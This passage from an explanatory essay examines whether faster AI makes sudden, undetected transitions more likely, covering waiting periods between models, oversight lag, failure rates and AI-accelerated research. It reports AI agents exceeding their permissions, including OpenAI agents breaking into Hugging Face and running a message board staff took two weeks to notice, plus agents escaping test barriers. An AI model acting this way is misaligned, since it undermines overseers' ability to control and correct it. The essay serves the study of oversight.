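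A model's overall progress can be smooth even when its individual abilities change abruptly. Suppose a model learns 1,000 small skills at random times during a 100-day training run, and learns each one within an hour. It learns about ten a day, so its average score rises almost evenly. But an overseer who cares about one particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a login system, sees that skill appear within an hour, and the average score gives little warning of when this will happen.

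"Abrupt" also has different meanings in these studies. Wei and colleagues compared separate models of different sizes, so the jumps they found are differences between models, not changes over time. Developers would meet such a jump when they trained the next, larger model. Researchers who study a single training run measure time in steps. If a run of 100,000 steps takes 100 days, a change that covers 1,000 steps takes a day, even though it looks like a vertical line on a graph. A developer who tests saved versions of the model every few hours could catch the change in progress if the tests cover the ability that is changing.

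*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, distinguishes between jumps created by the score, steep changes that only approximate a true break, and the formation of a new mechanism. A smoother score would help with the first, but only a test of the model's internal workings would probably detect a new mechanism before the behaviour changes. Researchers are looking for early signs of such mechanisms.

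### When new models arrive faster than people can assess them

Whether abilities arrive smoothly or in jumps, people need time to examine each new system. Sienicki and Sienicki express the worry as

*τ*(capability) < *τ*(response).

The left side is the typical time between important changes to the systems in use, and the right side is the time people need to assess a change and put adequate safeguards in place.

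Sienicki and Sienicki warn that this condition doesn't mean safety must fall further behind with every new model. Suppose a company puts a new model into use every two months and takes three months to assess each one. If a single team assesses them one after another, the backlog grows by two models a year. If two teams share the work, they finish assessing each model three months after its release, so one or two unassessed models are in use at any time, but the number doesn't grow. The company could also keep each model out of use until its assessment is finished, so that no unassessed model is in use.

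The size of the changes matters too. Six small updates a year may all be covered by restrictions the company designed for much more capable systems. One large change every two years could make those restrictions useless, even if the company had plenty of time to assess it.

To show that the gap is widening, one would have to compare rates of growth. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control as

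*G* = *C*(AI) − *C*(control).

The gap widens only if the first term grows faster than the second. Nobody has a common scale for the two terms, so for now the equation can help organise an assessment but can't produce a number. A widening gap may still leave a sufficient safety margin for a while, and a constant gap may already be too large. Smooth growth can also cause trouble without an abrupt jump, because it can place increasing demands on safeguards.

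### Waiting periods between models

A company can give people more time by delaying the use of a new model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, and rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

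One of its proposals, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. During this period, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve later models. A government agency could make the period much longer. The aim is to keep AI systems from building their own successors without human involvement.

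Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

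The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, estimated how long such measures would delay more powerful AI. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to calculate the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their results are not independent evidence.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks later | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
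| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; 4 weeks for automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |

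Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. That effect is small partly because other research continues in the meantime. Gould and Bostock similarly argue that waiting periods have a modest effect because researchers carry on with the best model already in use. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, a model that is 60 days behind can handle tasks about 70 per cent as long as the newest one can. If it doubled every month, the figure would be only 25 per cent, and the wait would hold researchers back much more.

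The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres per hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85 when it ought to stop.

The estimates in the table measure how much later powerful AI would arrive, which is what matters if the world needs years to prepare for it. They don't measure how much time people gain to examine a particular model. The six-week delay gave Anthropic six weeks to work on its security before training began, even if it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

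A waiting period helps with assessment only if it lasts at least as long as the assessment. Two weeks is enough for many standard tests, but it would barely have been enough in OpenAI's case, where an internal team took about two weeks to notice the agents' message board. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, expects longer waits to become necessary because some problems are hard to find quickly, such as those involving many agents, long tasks or memory.

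annawang's proposal also covers more than Amodei's. Under Amodei's rule, a company could use a new model immediately for anything except research on more capable models. annawang would ban all internal use other than safety testing until a set number of days after the developer files a digital fingerprint of the model with an auditor. The period would start at 10 days and could rise to 90. Developers would submit saved versions throughout training, so the waits could overlap with further training instead of delaying it.

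A weakness of any fixed period is that it ends on schedule, whether or not people have understood the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a limit that would last until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support the idea but prefer other measures, partly because developers could get around this one. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly, so it could stay within the limit.

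Waiting periods mainly delay the decision to give a system more freedom. They protect much less against a system that exceeds its limits during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did. If developers test a model for 60 days on computers with a weak barrier to the internet, the model has that long to get through the barrier.

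## Whether speed makes sudden transitions more likely or only more varied

Faster AI systems could make sudden transitions more frequent, or they could only make transitions more varied. These two claims are easy to confuse because the same evidence can support both.

### Defining the two claims

Sudden transitions are "more likely" if more of them happen per year of clock time. They are only "more varied" if the number per year stays the same but they differ more in how long they take and how they unfold.

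Let *M* be the number of transitions per year, sudden or not, and *q* the share that finish before the people responsible have detected them and responded. The number of sudden transitions per year is then

*S* = *M* × *q*.

Sudden transitions become more likely if *S* rises, either because transitions of every kind become more common or because more of them are too short to catch. Greater variety means that the lengths of transitions spread out while *M* stays the same. That spread alone doesn't determine whether *q* rises or falls.

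The simplest measure of spread is a ratio, such as the length of the longest transition divided by the length of the shortest. If every transition becomes ten times shorter, people will miss more of them, but the ratio doesn't change. The ratio grows only if the short transitions speed up more than the long ones.

Having more sudden transitions per year doesn't always mean having more in total. Sandberg points out that people who move faster through a dangerous period spend less time in it, though they also have less time to prepare for each change. If sudden transitions become twice as frequent but are possible for only five years instead of ten, the total stays the same.

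Bostrom and others have argued that AI will bring very rapid change. The claim that speed only makes transitions more varied is an inference from the many time scales on which AI systems work, and none of these writers state it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) supports part of the claim, because it predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science much more than drug development, which depends on slow experiments. But the paper also argues that AI could soon drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, so it predicts that change will become faster overall as well as more uneven.

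Large changes varied greatly in length before computers existed. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) includes in its list of historical turning points the Black Death, which upset Europe's labour markets in four years, and writing, which took centuries to spread. Makrehchi finds it reassuring that institutions eventually adapted to every such change, but this is less reassuring for someone who has to notice a change while there is still time to stop it.

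### More episodes in a day

Faster systems get through more work, which gives them more opportunities to fail. Call one run of an agent on one task an episode, and suppose that each has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, such as the agent exceeding its permissions. If the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* episodes is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*.

A company that runs 10,000 episodes a day has about a 1 per cent chance of a failure on any given day. If it runs a million a day, the chance is 63 per cent. Over a year, it should expect about four failures in the first case and 365 in the second, even though the agents are equally reliable in both.

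Real episodes are not independent, however. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a situation that makes one copy fail may make many fail. Suppose failures still average one a day but arrive in batches of 1,000. A batch then comes about once every 1,000 days, so the chance of any failure on a given day is only about 0.1 per cent. Incidents are rarer, but a company would find 1,000 simultaneous failures much harder to contain than one.

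Speed also helps developers find faults before they release a system. Sandberg notes that testers usually have to run software for a time proportional to the average time between failures, and that internal faults appear sooner in a fast system. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million episodes, a developer needs about three million test episodes. Running them takes 300 days at 10,000 a day, or three days at a million a day.

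Faults that depend on people or the outside world take longer to show up. For example, an accounting agent might go wrong only when real customers dispute their bills at the end of the year, and running the agent faster doesn't make those disputes happen sooner.

People also need time to correct a fault after finding it. If a repair takes a week and the agents keep working, a company that runs a million episodes a day should expect seven more failures during that week. A company that runs 10,000 a day would have a 7 per cent chance of at least one. More episodes therefore make sudden transitions more likely unless testing removes faults quickly or the company stops its agents during repairs.

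### Speed thresholds

A small gain in speed can matter a great deal if it takes a system past a threshold. A voice agent that takes 40 seconds to answer is useless on the telephone, and so is one that takes 20, but one that answers in a third of a second can do the work of a call centre. The agent may therefore become useful suddenly, even if its speed has risen smoothly for years.

Sandberg gives the example of driving. People plan a trip over a few minutes, so the computers of the 1990s were already fast enough to plan one for them. Driving requires decisions within seconds, or tens of seconds at most, and Sandberg says that in 2006 computers became fast enough for cars to drive themselves in natural surroundings. Faster computers have improved the quality of driving since then, but the basic ability arrived fairly abruptly.

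Faster computing was probably not the only cause of the rapid improvement in driverless vehicles. In March 2004 the best vehicle in a desert race organised by the American military's research agency covered about 12 kilometres before it got stuck. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 212-kilometre course. Computers had not become nearly 18 times faster in those 19 months, so better software and sensors must explain much of the improvement.

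Waymo, the best-known driverless car company, opened a service without safety drivers to the general public only in October 2020. The new ability had appeared abruptly, but people took another 15 years to give the cars that much freedom, and they did so deliberately.

Each threshold also accounts for only one transition, so a steady rise in speed produces more transitions per year only while it keeps reaching new thresholds. Nobody knows how many thresholds remain or how close together they are.

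Thresholds can help controllers as well. Sandberg describes Japan's earthquake warning system, which stops trains before the shaking reaches them. A damaging earthquake wave travels at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so a train 70 kilometres away has about 20 seconds. A warning that takes 25 seconds arrives too late, but one that takes 5 seconds leaves the train 15 seconds to brake. A monitor for AI agents could become useful just as abruptly once it was fast enough to check each action before the action took effect.

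### Competition that removes slow people

Sandberg describes "fastest takes all" competition, in which being first matters more than being good. He cites estimates that a one-millisecond advantage in share trading is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. Technology companies often gain by releasing a bare version of a product before their rivals, then find its security and privacy flaws hard to fix.

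People who supervise machines face the same pressure. As military drones become faster, their pilots become the slowest part of the system. Pilots may be blamed for poor performance if they stop to consider whether an attack is right, or for a wrong decision if they hurry.

A company can profit from removing a check even when keeping it would be better overall. Suppose that human approval delays a new agent by one day, which costs the company $2 million in lost sales. The approval has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a failure that would cost the company $500 million, so it saves the company $500,000 on average. Dropping the approval therefore gains the company $1.5 million on average. But if the failure would also cost other people $5 billion, the approval saves them an average of $5 million, and dropping it causes an average net loss of $3.5 million.

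Sandberg also describes a model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which several teams race to build the first transformative AI and safety work slows them down. The race tends to end in unsafe AI, and the risk grows when the teams know more about each other's progress. So if companies publish how quickly they are advancing, they warn the public but may also spur on their competitors.

However, competition favors speed only up to a point. Extra speed costs money, and in an ordinary market companies stop paying for it once it costs more than it earns. A fast system also needs information to make a good decision. If a bank needs three days to find out whether a borrower's documents are genuine, an agent that approves the loan in one second takes a risk that a rival may sensibly avoid.

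Companies do sometimes slow down. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses graded attempts at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that one restriction may do little to slow the company as a whole. In August OpenAI tightened its security rules for a new model, Astra. Over the following week, the computing power its researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, though they made up for about 85 per cent of the drop by moving work to other models.

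Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules that same weekend. His call for rules that bind every company suggests that one company would find it hard to slow down alone. Companies therefore face real pressure to remove people, but that pressure doesn't determine what they do.

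### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI research itself is the most powerful way for speed to produce more transitions. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". AI systems already do a substantial part of AI research at the leading companies, but they are far from running the whole process alone.

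Until June 2026, the coding agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. An hour of an agent's work may be less useful than an hour of a researcher's. The agents did very little high-level planning, and people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

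The agents have since improved. According to OpenAI figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

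Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but research didn't necessarily become eight times faster. When Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, analysed the figure, one reader replied that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas, but the team finds good ones about as often as before.

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

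- Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.
- Scores on Anthropic's main index of abilities have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- The factor falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers.
- AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although METR is very unsure of this figure.

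If these estimates are right, progress without AI's help would be only about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as the cause and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

News reports made the result sound broader than it was. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic develops its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but METR's estimate covers only abilities on well-specified tasks. Readers also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

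The assessment also shows how long it can take to detect even a gradual change. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of the same document expressed less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, in which case the public learned of it almost four months later.

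Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing abilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI systems that help people design, train and debug their successors. An executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than METR's assessment, and it doesn't show how much faster the lab has become.

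### When acceleration sustains itself

Progress can double in pace without turning into an explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when it would keep accelerating even if a company stopped adding staff and computing power. Better AI has to speed up research enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. They express the condition as a product of three numbers:

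*a* × *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the return to research, or how quickly algorithms improve compared with how quickly research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the researchers set *a* at about 1. *b* is the effect of better AI on research effort, and *c* is the effect of better algorithms on AI's abilities. From past models, they estimate *c* at 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The condition then requires *b* to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research at least 15 per cent more productive.

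Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a period in which Anthropic's models gained 16 points. At the end of it, the company's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. The gain per point was therefore

4^(1/16) − 1 = 0.09,

or 9 per cent. At 15 per cent per point, they would have become about nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that even the fourfold estimate is too high. If the true gain was only twofold, it works out at about 4 per cent per point.

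By this calculation, AI's contribution was too small for acceleration to sustain itself. But that contribution may be growing, since an improvement in ability helps research more when models can already do useful work. The researchers therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Computing power may be an obstacle, because AI researchers can propose ideas quickly but the company still has to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. As Amdahl's law implies, more ideas would help less if every chip was already in use. Companies may also run short of money, electricity or places to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

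AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. Training then needs just over half as much computing power as before. Further gains in the same process barely help, so progress jumps and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and consider such spurts very likely.

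These spurts would make transitions more varied as well as more frequent. Abilities that developers can test automatically, such as programming and mathematics, might advance in weeks, while those that depend on slow real-world feedback might take years.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of an AI-driven acceleration differ partly because they concern different events.

| Forecaster | Date | Event | Chance or timing |
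|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting | August 2025 | Effective computing power, which includes the gains from better algorithms, grows three times as fast by 2029 | 8% |
| AI experts in the same study | August 2025 | The same | 20% |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | March 2025 | A century of technological progress in less than a decade | Likely once AI can replace human researchers |
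| Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI system that could build its own successor without human help | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | The company's target is March 2028 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2026 | Self-sustaining acceleration | Not yet, but possible in the near future |

The two percentages from August 2025 come from a METR study, and Cunningham and colleagues report them alongside Clark's forecast. They are lower than his partly because they concern the speed of progress, not whether AI could do the research alone. They also came before the acceleration at Anthropic, so the same people might well give higher figures now. Clark and OpenAI know the most about current systems but have a commercial interest in how powerful those systems appear.

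*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its forecast on the growth in the supply of AI labour. Each year, the computing power companies have for running models grows about 2.5-fold, and a model of a given ability needs only about a tenth as much of it to run. Together these changes would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year, while the world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent. Discoveries would not increase 25-fold, because the limits on computing power and experiments still apply.

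Even if progress accelerated rapidly, most of these changes would still take far longer than a moment in human terms. If progress became three times as fast, a year's worth would take four months.

A tenfold acceleration would leave people too little time to respond to some events, even if they noticed them immediately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the past century squeezed into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they'd had to decide within 24 hours.

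### How greater variety can produce sudden transitions

If ten transitions each last 13 months, and the people responsible need one month to detect a transition and can then stop it immediately, they miss none of them.

If the ten transitions are instead spread out, lasting 10 minutes, 6 hours, 4 days, 3 weeks, 11 months, 15 months, 3 years, 8 years, 15 years and 30 years, the median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth, is still 13 months. The average is now almost six years, more than five times as long as before, but the four shortest transitions finish before anyone notices.

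Greater variety alone raised the number of sudden transitions from zero to four, even though the average transition became slower, so the two claims are compatible.

Greater variety doesn't always have this effect. If all ten transitions had lasted one week, people would have missed every one, and varying their lengths could only have made some long enough to catch. The effect depends on whether the typical transition lasts longer than the time people need to detect and stop it.

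The table shows both cases for a large number of transitions, assuming their lengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With a spread factor of 10, about two thirds of the transitions last between a tenth and ten times the typical length.

| Spread factor | Share over within a month if the typical length is 13 months | Share over within a month if the typical length is one week |
|---|---|---|
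| 2 | 0.01% | 98% |
| 4 | 3% | 85% |
| 10 | 13% | 74% |
| 100 | 29% | 62% |

If developers test often, the 13-month column is probably the better guide to abilities that models gain in training, which usually takes weeks to months. The other column may be a better guide to agents that exceed their limits, because they can finish in minutes or days while people may need weeks to notice. Greater variety would make a smaller share of these agents' transitions sudden, but most would still be sudden until people noticed them sooner.

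Shortening every transition can increase the share that people miss by more than making their lengths more varied does. If the typical length falls from 13 months to 1.3 months and the spread factor stays at 2, that share rises from 0.01 per cent to 35 per cent, which is higher than the figure in the 13-month column for a spread factor of 100. A tenfold gain in thinking speed would shorten transitions this much only if they involve little waiting.

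### What each side must concede

Nobody has counted sudden transitions, so those who say that speed makes them more likely cannot show that the number per year is rising. The arguments from episodes, thresholds, competition and AI research give reasons to expect a rise, but each depends on something else staying slow. If testing, monitoring and response speed up as much as the agents do, the share of transitions that people miss need not grow.

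Automating AI research might even improve oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automated researchers widen the gap by producing more code and experiments to review, and a company that employs fewer people has fewer reviewers. But automated researchers also leave detailed records, can build better monitoring tools and could free people to spend more time on oversight. Companies could instead use the time saved to make AI more powerful, so they have to choose to narrow the gap.

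If most transitions last longer than the detection lag, a wider spread of durations will produce more sudden ones, so speed can't make transitions more varied without also making sudden ones more likely. Those who say that speed only adds variety also have to defend the assumption that the number of transitions stays the same. If Anthropic's models really do improve twice as fast, they may gain new abilities twice as often. People would then miss twice as many per year, even if they missed the same share as before.

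Better records could narrow the disagreement. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how researchers spend their time, how often AI systems try to undermine the people in charge, and how many errors slip past reviewers. A company could also record when each incident began, when a responsible person learned of it and when it ended. With enough records, researchers could count the transitions and calculate what share were sudden, though they would miss any that nobody discovered.
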